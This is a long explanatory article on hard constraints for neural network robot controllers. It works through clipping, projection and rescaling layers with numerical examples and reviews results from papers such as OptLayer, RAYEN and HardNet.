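# Hard constraints on neural network controllers: what the guarantees cover in robots and physical processes, and why generated code is harder

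## What it means to constrain a controller's output

A neural network controller steers a machine by turning measurements into instructions many times a second, such as how hard a motor in a robot arm should push or how far a valve in a chemical plant should open. Engineers train the network rather than write rules for it, so nobody can tell by inspecting it what it will do in a situation that the training did not include. One response is to build the controller so that certain limits hold whatever the network has learned, for example that the motor never receives a torque above its rating or that the arm never turns past its mechanical stop. Researchers call these limits hard constraints. They differ a good deal in what they cover and in what their proofs assume.

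The *state* of a robot arm's joint is what one needs to know to predict its motion, here its angle and the speed at which it turns. The *command* is what the controller sends to the machine at one time step, here a torque (a turning force) for the motor. The *policy* is the function from state to command, in this case a neural network. Policy and machine form a *closed loop* because each command changes the state, which is then the policy's next input. Users of Franka Robotics' arms supply a function that receives the robot's state and returns a command 1,000 times a second. The company's *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists the bounds those commands must satisfy on each joint's angle, speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). For users who command torques directly, it also limits how quickly the torque may change. If a command breaks one of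 these conditions, the system raises an error and stops the motion.

Many policies come from *reinforcement learning*. A training program tries commands, usually in a simulator, scores the results with a numerical reward, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward. For the joint, the reward might grow as the arm nears a target angle. Nothing in this procedure keeps the torque or the angle within limits. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees of each family of learning methods and lists "none intrinsic" for reinforcement learning without a model of the machine.

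### Hard, probable, average and soft

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) writes a safety requirement as an inequality, c(x, u, w) ≤ 0, where x is the state, u the command and w a disturbance such as an unknown load. For a torque limit, c is the size of the torque minus the largest torque allowed. A *hard constraint* requires the inequality to hold at every time step. For a neural network policy, it must therefore hold for every input, regardless of the weights or training data.

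A probabilistic constraint allows exceptions, and its strength depends heavily on whether the probability applies to each step or to the whole run. Brunke and colleagues require the inequality to hold with probability at least p at each step. At 1,000 commands a second, p = 0.999 permits one violation per second on average. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applies the probability to the whole run, so that the state stays in the safe set from the first step to the last with probability at least 1 − δ.

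Reinforcement learning researchers often require only that the expected total of some safety cost over a run stay within a budget. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the budget allows an average of one unsafe step per run. A policy that takes exactly one unsafe step in every run meets the budget. So does a policy that takes none in 99 runs out of 100 and 100 in the remaining one, although its chance of a fully safe run is 99% rather than zero. A very tight budget does help, because if the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, then the chance of any unsafe step is also at most δ. But the converse is false, and Mestres and colleagues stress that the two formulations are not equivalent.

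Their own probabilistic guarantee has several conditions. They prove that, if training starts from a safe policy, then with high probability the chance of leaving the safe set stays below δ plus an error term throughout training. More simulated runs per update shrink the error term, but never below the bias of the estimates, and the number of runs the theorem requires grows faster than the number of weights in the network. The chance of leaving the safe set is also measured over starting states drawn from one fixed distribution. They ran the resulting policies on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone, but acknowledge that their implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions.

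A *soft constraint* discourages violations but does not rule them out. It usually takes the form of a penalty, so the training objective becomes the task cost plus a coefficient times some measure of the violation. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object that a fixed coefficient turns a requirement into a trade-off, and they give a small example in which no coefficient works. The problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x equals ε. The penalty version drops the limit and minimises cos x + c·sin x instead. That function is concave, so its minimum is always at an end of the interval. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is broken. For c above 1 it is at 0, which respects the limit but has the highest possible task cost.

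A better penalty applies only once sin x exceeds ε. With a large enough weight, it gives the right answer in this example, and Ramirez and colleagues exempt such penalties from their criticism. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems (roughly, those whose objective has a single valley), a sufficiently large linear penalty on violations gives exactly the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but that is not the main difficulty.

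The main problem is that a training objective adds up costs only over the inputs that occurred in training, so a network can score perfectly and still behave in any way on an input far from them. Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, trained small networks on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, with limits on the output, and tested them from −2 to 2. The largest violation, averaged over five runs, was 3.70 with a penalty for violations, 3.16 with no penalty, and zero with the limits built into the network's last layer. This is a toy problem with one input, but a closed loop makes matters worse, because the policy's own commands determine which states come next and a small error can take the machine into states that the training never visited. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, similarly point out that even a correctly defined reward does not guarantee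 a safe policy.

### The command, the state and the world

How firmly a constraint holds is one matter. What it is about is another, and here the word "safe" hides large differences.

The weakest guarantee covers only the command. The *feasible set* is the set of all outputs that satisfy the constraints at a given moment, and the guarantee is that every command lies in it. For a joint with a torque limit of 10 newton-metres, the feasible set is the interval from −10 to 10 newton-metres.

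Respecting the torque limit does not keep the joint from hitting its stop. If the joint has a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² and there is no friction or gravity, full torque changes its speed by 10 radians per second each second. At 4 radians per second, braking at full torque takes 4²/(2 × 10) = 0.8 radians. If the joint is only half a radian from the stop, its angle is still within the allowed range, but the arm will hit the stop at about 2.4 radians per second even if the policy brakes at full torque from then on. Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that some states satisfy the constraints but make a later violation unavoidable.

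So a guarantee about the state over time must cover a smaller region that the machine never leaves once it starts inside. Control theorists call this property *forward invariance*. For the joint, one such region is the set of states where the square of the speed towards the stop is at most 20 times the remaining distance. From any of these states, full braking can still halt the joint before it hits the stop, so a policy that brakes in time can keep the joint in the region indefinitely.

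Some safety requirements depend on the world around the machine as well as on the machine's own state. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop, reported in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), offered definitions of safety that ranged from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen". Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, define physical safety as the avoidance of an unsafe set of physical states, which is the kind of property an invariant region can guarantee. They contrast it with semantic safety, such as not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy or not leaving a blanket on a space heater, and consider it infeasible to list all such rules. The rules also change with context. In an example from *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm carries a cup of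 water over a laptop without touching anything. The path passes a collision check, though a spill would ruin the laptop. With a shelf between the cup and the laptop, the same path is much less risky.

### What a guarantee takes for granted

All of these guarantees fit one form: *under assumptions A, for all inputs in X, property P holds*. Here it is for the torque limit. Let the network put out any finite number z, and let the last line of the controller compute the command as 10·tanh(z), where tanh is a smooth function whose values never leave the range from −1 to 1. Then:

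- A: the processor executes that last line correctly on a finite z, and nothing alters the result before it goes out.
- X: every state that the sensors could report, including false ones.
- P: the commanded torque lies between −10 and 10 newton-metres.

The list under A is very short. Inertia and friction don't appear in it, and the sensors may be broken. (Whether the motor then delivers the torque it receives is a question about the motor.)

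More elaborate theorems take the same form. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves that its network's output satisfies any number of linear inequalities for every input, even when the inequalities change with the input. The proof assumes that the inequalities vary continuously and that at least one output satisfies them all. The second assumption is easy to overlook. When the joint is moving at 4 radians per second, half a radian from its stop, no torque within the limit can halt the arm in time. If the constraints include both the torque limit and stopping in time, no output satisfies them and the theorem no longer applies.

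A guarantee about the state over time has more requirements, starting with *known dynamics*, which are equations that predict how a command changes the state. Krasowski and colleagues do not require the equations to be exact, but the model must cover everything relevant to safety that the real system can do. They say hard guarantees are not available without such a model. The difference between the equations and the machine is called the *model mismatch*. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests its effect. A learned component of the safety filter assumed a friction coefficient of 1.0, and the researchers lowered the real value to 0.70. On 16 obstacle layouts at 4 metres per second, the filtered system was unsafe on one, while the planner without the filter was unsafe on seven. The filter still looks well worth using, although 16 layouts is a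 small sample (p = 0.07). But the one unsafe run shows that a guarantee derived for one friction value doesn't carry over to another.

The guarantee also needs correct sensing. If the joint's sensor overstates the distance to the stop by 0.3 radians, even a flawless braking rule brakes 0.3 radians late. Safety proofs commonly set this problem aside. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) starts from a perfect observer paired with a controller that keeps the state in the safe set, and describes some idealisation of this kind as common practice in controller design.

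Timing also matters. A digital controller holds each command fixed until the next one, and *Barrier Certificate Synthesis for Non-Polynomial Robotic Dynamics via Polynomial Lifting* (2026) points out that a condition that holds at the sampling instants can fail between them. At 4 radians per second, the joint moves 0.004 radians in one millisecond, which a small margin absorbs, but it moves 1.6 radians during a delay of 400 milliseconds.

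Delays of that size occur when large networks run on modest hardware, and they interact with sensing errors. Liu and Thapa Magar (2026), in *When Delay Meets Drift*, ran 4,000 simulated episodes of a policy that steers a robot arm from camera images. They counted a violation whenever the arm knocked an uninvolved object more than 2 centimetres or pressed on something it shouldn't with more than 150 newtons of force. With the camera where it had been in training, a delay of 400 milliseconds raised the share of episodes with a violation from 4.5% to 8%. With the camera turned by 60 degrees, the same delay raised it from 21.5% to 58.5%. The study tested only one policy, which had no formal guarantee, so the results don't show a guarantee failing. They do suggest that testing sensing errors and delays separately, then adding their effects, can badly underestimate the risk.

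Finally, many methods solve a small optimisation problem at every time step, and they need *a solver that finishes*. Zhao and colleagues separate methods whose outputs always satisfy the constraints from methods that do so only "asymptotically", meaning that the violation shrinks towards zero as the solver keeps iterating. A motor needs its command on time, so the solver may have to stop while some violation remains. Engineers can at least check whether the solver finishes in time. Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, measured a worst case of 28.04 microseconds on a motor drive that allows 150 per step. They also offer a faster, learned approximation of the solver, but state that the formal guarantee covers only the exact version.

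The dissertation *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) lists its assumptions more plainly than most work does: an accurate dynamics model, available state estimates, and either deployment within the training conditions or a model that generalises beyond them. On real robots, safety margins served as a buffer against errors in the dynamics model and state estimates. The need for such assumptions is one reason soft constraints remain in use. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends combining soft penalties during training with a hard filter on the commands once the machine is running.

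A guarantee about the world needs more than this list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for a *specification* that states formally which effects are acceptable, a mathematical model of the world that covers every future effect relevant to the specification, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof connecting the two. For the cup of water, the model would have to include laptops, spills and shelves. In practice, engineers often weaken P instead. Krasowski and colleagues describe "legal" or "passive" safety, which a self-driving car can satisfy even if it crashes, as long as the collision was unavoidable and someone else caused it.

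### Building a constraint in, or proving it afterwards

The line with tanh makes P true by construction. P holds for every setting of the weights, so training and retraining cannot break it. The alternative, *verification*, is to train an ordinary network, freeze its weights, and prove that the network satisfies P for all inputs in X. Verification does not change the network, but it can fail, either because the network breaks the limit for some input or because the verifier cannot determine whether it does. Any later change to the weights requires a new proof.

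Building a constraint into a controller requires more than verification, which only checks outputs that the network already produces. The designer must define the feasible set for every possible input and have a way to compute a point inside it fast enough for the control loop. A torque limit is a simple case that takes one line of code.

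## Keeping each command inside a fixed set: clipping, projection and rescaling

One line of code can enforce a torque limit because the feasible set is a fixed interval. If a robot has several motors, each with its own limit, the feasible set is a box, and the same line can be applied to each motor separately. Engineers use either *clipping* or *squashing*. Clipping replaces a torque outside the interval with the nearest limit and leaves other torques unchanged. Squashing applies tanh, as in the torque example, so the torque approaches the limit without reaching it. Common reinforcement learning programs already use tanh for this, as Kasaura, Miura and colleagues (2023) note in *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints*.

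Clipping and tanh affect training differently. Training follows a gradient, which measures how the result would change if an output changed slightly. If the limit is 7 and the network outputs 8, clipping returns 7. It would also return 7 for 8.1, so the gradient is zero and that output contributes nothing to training. The slope of tanh gets very small for inputs far from zero, but it never reaches zero.

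Neither version can handle a limit that several motors share. Suppose two motors draw on one power supply. Each may produce at most 7 newton-metres in either direction, and the sizes of the two torques may add up to at most 10. If the policy outputs (8, 6), clipping gives (7, 6), which adds up to 13 and exceeds the shared limit.

### The nearest allowed command

*Projection* replaces the request with the nearest point of the feasible set. For a request u, it finds the x that minimises ½‖x − u‖², half the squared distance, subject to linear inequalities aᵀx ≤ b, where aᵀx is a weighted sum of the commands. A problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a *quadratic program*, and standard solvers handle small ones quickly. The shared limit becomes four such inequalities, one for each combination of signs: x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 10, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10 and −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 10.

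If only one inequality stands in the way, the answer has a closed form:

u′ = u − a · max(0, aᵀu − b) / ‖a‖²

The shortest path to a flat boundary is perpendicular to it, and so parallel to a. Moving back by t·a lowers aᵀu by t‖a‖², so removing an excess of aᵀu − b requires t = (aᵀu − b)/‖a‖². If there is no excess, the maximum is zero and the request is unchanged. For (8, 6) and the shared limit, a is (1, 1), the excess is 4 and ‖a‖² is 2, so each torque falls by 2, giving (6, 4). This point also satisfies the individual limits, so it is the nearest point in the whole feasible set.

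In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) built a "safety layer" on this formula for cases where nobody has written down the inequality. A network learns from logged data how a command changes a monitored quantity, such as the distance to a wall. Its prediction is linear in the command, so the formula applies. With several constraints, the layer computes the coefficient max(0, aᵀu − b)/‖a‖² for each one and applies only the correction with the largest coefficient. This gives the true projection if at most one constraint is binding at the solution. Dalal and colleagues consider that assumption reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, since only one obstacle is the closest at any time.

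Assuming that only one limit needs correcting at a time is a poor assumption for shared torque limits. If the request is (12, 5), the first motor's own limit has a coefficient of 5 and the shared limit has one of 3.5. The layer corrects only the limit with the larger coefficient and returns (7, 5), which adds up to 12 and exceeds the shared limit of 10. The true projection is (7, 3), where both limits bind. The guarantee also depends on the learned model. Dalal and colleagues kept a small margin for inertia in their simulations and saw no violations during training, but this is an experimental result for those tasks.

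Another shortcut is to apply the formula for one constraint after another. For (12, 5), this gives first (7, 5) and then (6, 4), which is feasible but further from the request than (7, 3). With other constraints, the result can be infeasible. Suppose the first torque may be at most 7 and the second may exceed the first by at most 1, and the policy requests (8, 12). The first correction gives (7, 12). The second gives (9, 10), which breaks the first limit again. In *PoSafeNet*, Wong, Xiao and Rus (2026) use such sequences. For soundness, they require that projecting onto one constraint does not break another of equal priority, which rules out sharp corners in the feasible set. Their navigation and manipulation tasks meet this condition. Their camera-based driving task may not, and they describe safety there as empirical.

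Without such special structure, projection needs the full solver at every time step.

### Shrinking the request along a ray

Rescaling doesn't need a solver. It starts from a point inside the feasible set, here zero torque, and moves in a straight line towards the request until it reaches the request or the boundary. For a request of (8, 6), the first motor's limit allows a factor of 7/8, the second motor's limit allows a factor of 1, and the shared limit allows 10/14. Rescaling uses the smallest factor, so the command is about (5.7, 4.3).

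| Method | Command | Sum of sizes | Distance from the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | (7, 6) | 13 (not allowed) | 1.00 |
| Projection | (6, 4) | 10 | 2.83 |
| Rescaling from zero | (5.7, 4.3) | 10 | 2.86 |

Rescaling keeps the proportions between the torques, while projection makes the smallest total change to them. The two results are close in this example, but they can differ a lot in a long, thin feasible set. If the first torque may be up to 10 and the second only up to 1, a request of (10, 2) projects to (10, 1), while rescaling from zero halves both torques and gives (5, 1). The difference matters if an engineer adds the layer to a finished policy, but hardly matters if the network trains with the layer in place, because it can learn to output different torques.

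Both methods map many requests to the same command. Projection maps (7, 5), (8, 6) and (9, 7) all to (6, 4), and rescaling maps (8, 6), (12, 9) and (16, 12) all to (5.7, 4.3). *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The gradient is zero in any direction that leaves the command unchanged. With rescaling, that is only the direction along the ray. With projection onto a corner of the feasible set, it is every direction, because requests of (12, 5) and (20, 8), and all requests near them, map to (7, 3). *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can leave the optimisation stuck indefinitely.

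A smooth version, which Kasaura and colleagues call radial squashing, loses none. It divides the request's distance from the centre by the distance to the boundary in the same direction, then applies tanh to that ratio. The request (8, 6) lies 1.4 times as far out as the boundary, and tanh(1.4) is about 0.89, so the command is 0.89 times the boundary point, or about (5.1, 3.8). In *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, Schneider and Kuhn (2026) prove that a related construction gives every request its own command. However, the command never quite reaches the boundary, so a policy that should use the full 10 newton-metres has to make its raw output ever larger to approach that limit.

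### OptLayer: projection on an industrial arm

In *OptLayer*, Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017) ran an early test of projection on a real robot. They first tried using penalties alone to teach a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, and with 1,000 it stayed near its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 earned similar rewards, but 200 led to half as many collisions. Even a well-chosen penalty works only after the arm has hit things many times, which is expensive on real hardware.

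The main experiments used a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. The command x was the change in the six joint angles over the next 0.1 seconds, so every limit had to become a linear inequality in x:

- **Speed.** A joint's change in angle may be at most its top speed times 0.1 seconds. These numbers never change.
- **Angle.** The change may be at most the distance left to the joint's limit. That number depends on the current angle, so the program updates it at every step.
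- **Torque.** The equations of motion give the torques that a set of joint accelerations requires. For a given posture and speed, acceleration is a linear function of x plus a constant, and so is torque. The calculation needs the masses and dimensions of the arm.
- **Collisions.** When two objects come within a set distance of each other, a rule limits how fast the gap may close. Suppose the rule starts at 20 centimetres, with a permitted closing speed of 0.3 metres per second that falls evenly to zero at 5 centimetres. At 10 centimetres, the gap may close at no more than 0.1 metres per second. Below 5 centimetres, it must widen.

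Pham and colleagues used 36 joint constraints, an upper and a lower limit on three quantities for each of six joints, and added 20 for collisions with the obstacle, the surroundings and the arm itself. The program read the joint limits from the robot's standard description file, but for the collision constraints the researchers had to build simplified convex shapes around each part of the arm by hand.

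The guarantee has this form:

- A: the arm's model and the measured obstacle position are correct, the arm carries out the commanded motion, at least one command satisfies all 56 inequalities, and the solver converges.
- X: all network outputs, in every state where A holds.
- P: the next joint step satisfies the 56 inequalities.

The solver runs for exactly ten iterations because the problems typically converge in about five, though this has only been observed, not proved. The inequalities also constrain only the next step, so an allowed command can lead to a state where no command is allowed.

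Pham and colleagues compared four ways of training, each for 7,000 simulated episodes:

| Training variant | Command the arm executes | What the network learns from | Episodes to an average reward of 700 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | raw | raw commands | 5,350 | 7 h 53 min |
| Learn predictions | projected | raw commands | 4,950 | 8 h 49 min |
| Learn corrections | projected | projected commands | never | – |
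| Learn both | projected | raw commands with a penalty for violations, then projected commands | 3,250 | 5 h 48 min |

The three variants with projection had no collisions. The unconstrained policy learned to reach the target but not to avoid the obstacle. Projection added about 4 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 60. "Learn predictions" needed fewer episodes than unconstrained training but took more time, because its episodes always ran to full length, while collisions ended unconstrained episodes early. Pham and colleagues think "learn corrections" failed because the projected commands were at first too far from anything the network would have produced itself.

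They then moved the policies from simulation to the real arm, where a camera tracked the target and the obstacle. The unconstrained policy reached a target behind a balloon and knocked the balloon over. The "learn both" policy, with the projection active, went around it. It also followed a target that a toy train carried around the balloon, and when someone moved the obstacle towards the arm, the arm backed away. The real arm also learned a simpler reaching task from scratch, with a cake as the obstacle, and did not touch the cake in six hours. These demonstrations are persuasive but few, and Pham and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints are only as reliable as the robot model and the camera.

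### Where to put the layer during training

In "learn predictions", training treats the projection as part of the robot and scores only the outcome of the network's command. The projection can instead be the last layer of the network, with gradients computed through it. Markgraf and colleagues compared the two approaches in theory and in simulation. Aliasing did more harm when the projection was inside the network, because the lost directions then disappear from the gradient. When the projection is outside, a second network that estimates future reward (the *critic*) smooths the effect. With a suitable penalty on the distance between raw and projected commands, projecting inside the network matched or beat projecting outside it in a range of environments.

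Kasaura and colleagues ran 13 algorithms on four simulated robots with various limits on torque and power, ten times each. Leaving the projection outside the network and training the critic on the raw commands was a strong baseline, especially with a penalty for violations. Rescaling did about as well as projection inside the network and took far less computing time. On a simulated running robot with a limit on total mechanical power, the average reward was 7,053 for projection inside the network, 7,245 for rescaling and 7,387 for radial squashing. The standard errors were around 200, so the three methods effectively tied.

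Smoothness did not always help, though. With one learning algorithm, radial squashing scored −2.3 on an arm task where most of the other methods scored about 18, and Kasaura and colleagues could not explain why.

### RAYEN: computing the ray exactly

Tordesillas, Klemm and colleagues (2023), in *RAYEN*, which they have since revised, developed rescaling into a general-purpose layer. Part of the work happens once, before training:

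1. Solve a series of small optimisation problems to remove redundant inequalities and to find any that together force an equality. (If x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 3, then x = 3.)
2. Rewrite the remaining constraints in coordinates that satisfy the equalities automatically.
3. Find an interior point z₀ by maximising the slack that all inequalities have at once.

The rest happens every time the network runs. The network outputs a vector v. The layer computes κ, the inverse of the distance from z₀ to the boundary in the direction of v, and then moves from z₀ along v by 1/κ or the length of v, whichever is shorter.

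For the two motors, z₀ is zero and v is (8, 6), which has length 10 and direction (0.8, 0.6). Moving one unit in this direction uses up a fraction of the slack in each linear inequality: 0.8/7 ≈ 0.11 for the first motor, 0.6/7 ≈ 0.09 for the second and 1.4/10 = 0.14 for the shared limit. The largest fraction is κ, so the boundary is 1/0.14 ≈ 7.1 away, and the command is again (5.7, 4.3). Using the inverse of the distance is convenient because κ is zero in any direction where the set has no boundary.

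Each type of constraint needs its own formula for κ, and RAYEN has four:

- Linear constraints need only the division above.
- Convex quadratic constraints, such as a cap on the sum of squared torques, need the solution of a quadratic equation.
- Second-order cone constraints also lead to a quadratic equation. Friction is an example, since the sideways force on a foot must stay below a fixed fraction of the force pressing it to the ground.
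- Linear matrix inequalities, which are common in stability proofs, require a matrix built from the outputs to have no negative eigenvalue. Here the layer computes the largest eigenvalue of a related matrix.

The guarantee has a short list of assumptions:

- A: the constraints are fixed, the feasible set is convex and has an interior point, and the computer's arithmetic is accurate.
- X: every input to the network, with any weights.
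- P: the output lies in the feasible set.

The method works on convex sets, which roughly means sets with no dents or holes, and on some other shapes. It doesn't need a solver, which might run out of time. The layer can produce every point in the set, so it doesn't rule out any allowed command.

#### Speed and violations

To test the layer, Tordesillas and colleagues trained networks to plan smooth trajectories through a corridor of obstacle-free regions. The harder of their two problems had 45 output variables, 1,072 linear inequalities and 72 quadratic limits on speed, acceleration and jerk. The inputs were the target position and three weights that set how much each kind of smoothness counts. These weights lay between 0 and 1 in training and in one test, and between 1 and 2 in another test.

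One competitor was DC3, a method by Priya Donti and colleagues that satisfies the equalities exactly and then reduces violations of the other constraints with small gradient steps. The table gives results for the harder problem. Violation is the squared distance to the feasible set, and Gurobi is a conventional solver that finds the true optimum.

| Method | Cost relative to the optimum | Violation, weights as in training | Violation, other weights | Microseconds per sample |
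|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 1.69 | 0.013 | 32 | 0.4 |
| DC3 | 1.09 | 0.0015 | 506 | 6,834 |
| Projection in use, penalty in training | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 11,750 |
| Projection in training and in use | 2.34 | 0 | 0 | 10,178 |
| RAYEN | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Gurobi | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 7,351 |

The DC3 row shows why "almost always feasible in testing" differs from a guarantee. DC3's violations were tiny on familiar inputs and enormous on others. The figures depend erratically on how heavily training penalised violations. The table gives results for DC3 and the penalty-only network at a penalty weight of 1,000. With a weight of 100, DC3's violation grew only from 0.04 on familiar inputs to 0.20 on unfamiliar ones. With 5,000, it grew from 0.0001 to 619, and DC3 failed to converge on 7.8% of samples. An engineer who chose the weight by testing on familiar inputs would have picked 5,000.

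The networks with projection never violated the constraints, as expected. Projecting during training as well as in use more than doubled the cost, probably because that network had no penalty to compensate for vanishing gradients.

Tordesillas and colleagues report that on the easier problem, RAYEN was 20 to 7,468 times faster than the other learned methods that satisfied all constraints. On the harder problem, it was about 2,100 to 2,400 times faster. But the times behind these ratios are averages over batches of 512 samples on a graphics processor. A control loop handles one state at a time, so its delay will be longer than 4.9 microseconds. The preparation before training took 13 seconds for the harder problem, which matters little if the constraints stay fixed.

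Tordesillas and colleagues trained a second network with the same layer, but computed the gradients as if the layer did nothing. Its outputs satisfied the constraints just as reliably, but their objective value, where lower is better, was 2.47 times the optimum, compared with 1.01 with the correct gradients. Training therefore affects the quality of the result but not the guarantee. Leaving the layer out of the gradient worked well in the reinforcement learning methods because they had a critic that learned from experience what the layer does to a command, whereas the planning network had no such critic.

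#### Constraints that change

A robot's constraints often depend on its state, as most of OptLayer's did. RAYEN then needs a new interior point at each step, unless one point is always inside the feasible set. Tordesillas and colleagues tested a case where zero is always inside. Six linear and two quadratic constraints on three variables changed with every sample, and the outputs satisfied all of them with an objective value within 6.1% of the optimum. Torque limits usually allow zero torque, so zero can serve as the interior point for them too. It can't for OptLayer's collision rule, because an arm that is too close to an obstacle must move away, which puts zero outside the feasible set.

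Most methods that do not need an interior point rely on iteration instead. *Convex-SKM-Net* (Zhu, Zhang and Hou, 2026) repeatedly approximates the convex constraints by flat ones near the current output and moves the output towards satisfying several of them at once. On a planning task for a simulated drone, all 3,000 test outputs met the constraints to within 0.001, taking 0.9 to 3.1 milliseconds each. DC3 met that tolerance on 99.4% of the longest plans and on all the shorter ones. Convex-SKM-Net's guarantee is only asymptotic, because the proof assumes unlimited iterations and exact arithmetic, while the program stops after a set number of iterations and reports whether the remaining violation is small enough. P is therefore weaker than RAYEN's, since the output is either within the tolerance or carries a warning, and someone still has to decide what the robot does after a warning.

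### Torque and current limits on a quadruped

Tordesillas and colleagues also tried RAYEN on an ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, with four kinds of limit:

- the torque of each joint
- a weighted sum of the sizes of all the torques, which stands for the total current through a fuse
- the same sum for each leg, because of the power connector
- a weighted sum of squared torques, which stands for the heat in the motors

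Clipping can enforce only the limits on single joints. The others tie joints together, just as the shared limit does in the two-motor example.

Here RAYEN limits torques computed from the network's output, rather than the output itself. The network outputs desired joint positions 50 times a second. Tordesillas and colleagues prefer position outputs because policies that use them are easier to train and more robust. A second loop runs 400 times a second and computes the torques that would pull the joints towards those positions, much as a spring and damper would. RAYEN shrinks these torques where necessary, and a last step converts them back into position targets for the motors. The limits were also active in training, so the policy could adapt to them.

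Tordesillas and colleagues gave the robot a fixed sequence of walking commands, with and without the layer, in simulation and on the real machine. In both settings, the commanded torques broke all four kinds of limit without the layer and none with it.

The experiment measured commanded torques and the sums computed from them. It did not measure falls or collisions, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. A robot that needs a burst of torque to catch itself after a stumble may not get it, and shrinking all the torques together weakens every leg at once. A comparison of how often the robot falls with and without the layer would have been informative.

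Even for torque and current, the guarantee covers only the command. A position target produces the intended torque only while the joint has the angle and speed used in the calculation. The current limits also depend on a motor's current being proportional to its torque, an assumption that Tordesillas and colleagues describe as common.

*Learning coordinated badminton skills for legged manipulators* (2025) takes a different approach to a similar problem. The researchers mounted an arm on an ANYmal, where a fuse limits the arm's current to 8 amperes. They estimated the current from the motors' heat losses plus their mechanical power, which is torque times speed, and used a training method that constrains this estimate but does not enforce the limit on each command. On the real robot, the policy never exceeded the limit, whereas a baseline trained with ordinary penalties did. The policy could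 still exceed it in a new situation. RAYEN's guarantee is stronger, but it covers a cruder approximation of the current. The badminton estimate accounts for speed, which matters because a motor that turns quickly can draw much more current than its torque alone would suggest.

The two ideas look compatible. Once the joint speeds are known, heat losses plus mechanical power form a convex quadratic function of the torques, and zero torque always satisfies the limit. RAYEN can handle this kind of constraint, which changes with the joint speeds but keeps a fixed interior point.

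## What the constraint layer costs, and which sets it can handle

A layer that always returned zero torque would satisfy every limit on the two motors but would be useless. Other layers could rule out good policies in ways that are harder to notice. So besides returning only allowed commands, a layer should let the network behind it approximate every allowed policy, and training should be able to find a good one.

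### Can the network still represent every allowed policy?

Ordinary neural networks are *universal approximators*: on a bounded range of inputs, a large enough network can come as close as desired to any continuous function. Min and Azizan prove that their layer, HardNet-Aff, preserves this property. It handles constraints of the form bˡ(x) ≤ A(x)y ≤ bᵘ(x), where x is the input, y is the output, and each row of the matrix A(x) defines one weighted sum of the outputs. If the network produces f, the layer returns

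y = f + A⁺[max(0, bˡ − Af) − max(0, Af − bᵘ)], with A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹

The square brackets contain the amount by which each weighted sum is too low or too high. Multiplying by A⁺ gives a change in the output that moves each violated sum exactly to its limit and leaves the others unchanged. Suppose the two motors have only two limits, 7 on the first torque and 10 on the sum. A request of (6, 6) breaks only the limit on the sum. The layer keeps the first torque at 6 and returns (6, 4), whereas projection would return (5, 5).

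The approximation theorem has these parts:

- A: every input allows at least one output, the rows of A(x) are linearly independent, A(x) varies continuously, and the inputs come from a closed and bounded set.
- X: all inputs in that set.
- P: if ordinary networks can approximate a function and the function satisfies the constraints, then networks with the layer can approximate it equally closely.

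The proof limits how much the layer can worsen an approximation. Let g be an allowed function and f an ordinary network within δ of it. Since g satisfies the constraints, f can break them by at most ‖A‖δ, where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector. The resulting correction is at most ‖A⁺‖ times the violation. Counting upper and lower limits separately, the layer's output is within (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖)δ of g. Continuity and the bounded set of inputs ensure that this factor never exceeds some number K, so an ordinary network within ε/K of g gives an output within ε of g. With the two limits above, K is about 6.2. K grows without bound as two rows of A become parallel, which is why the theorem needs independent rows.

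The factor is 1 for projection onto a convex set, because projecting a point never moves it further from any point in the set. Min and Azizan use this to prove a similar theorem for HardNet-Cvx, a version that computes the projection with a numerical solver.

Both theorems establish that a suitable network exists, but they don't limit its size or guarantee that training will find it. Min and Azizan tested training on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. Two linear inequalities, which changed with the vehicle's position, constrained its command.

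| Policy | Cost | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 422 | 158 |
| Network with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.9 |
| HardNet-Aff | 519 | 0 |
| Conventional controller with projection | 948 | 0 |

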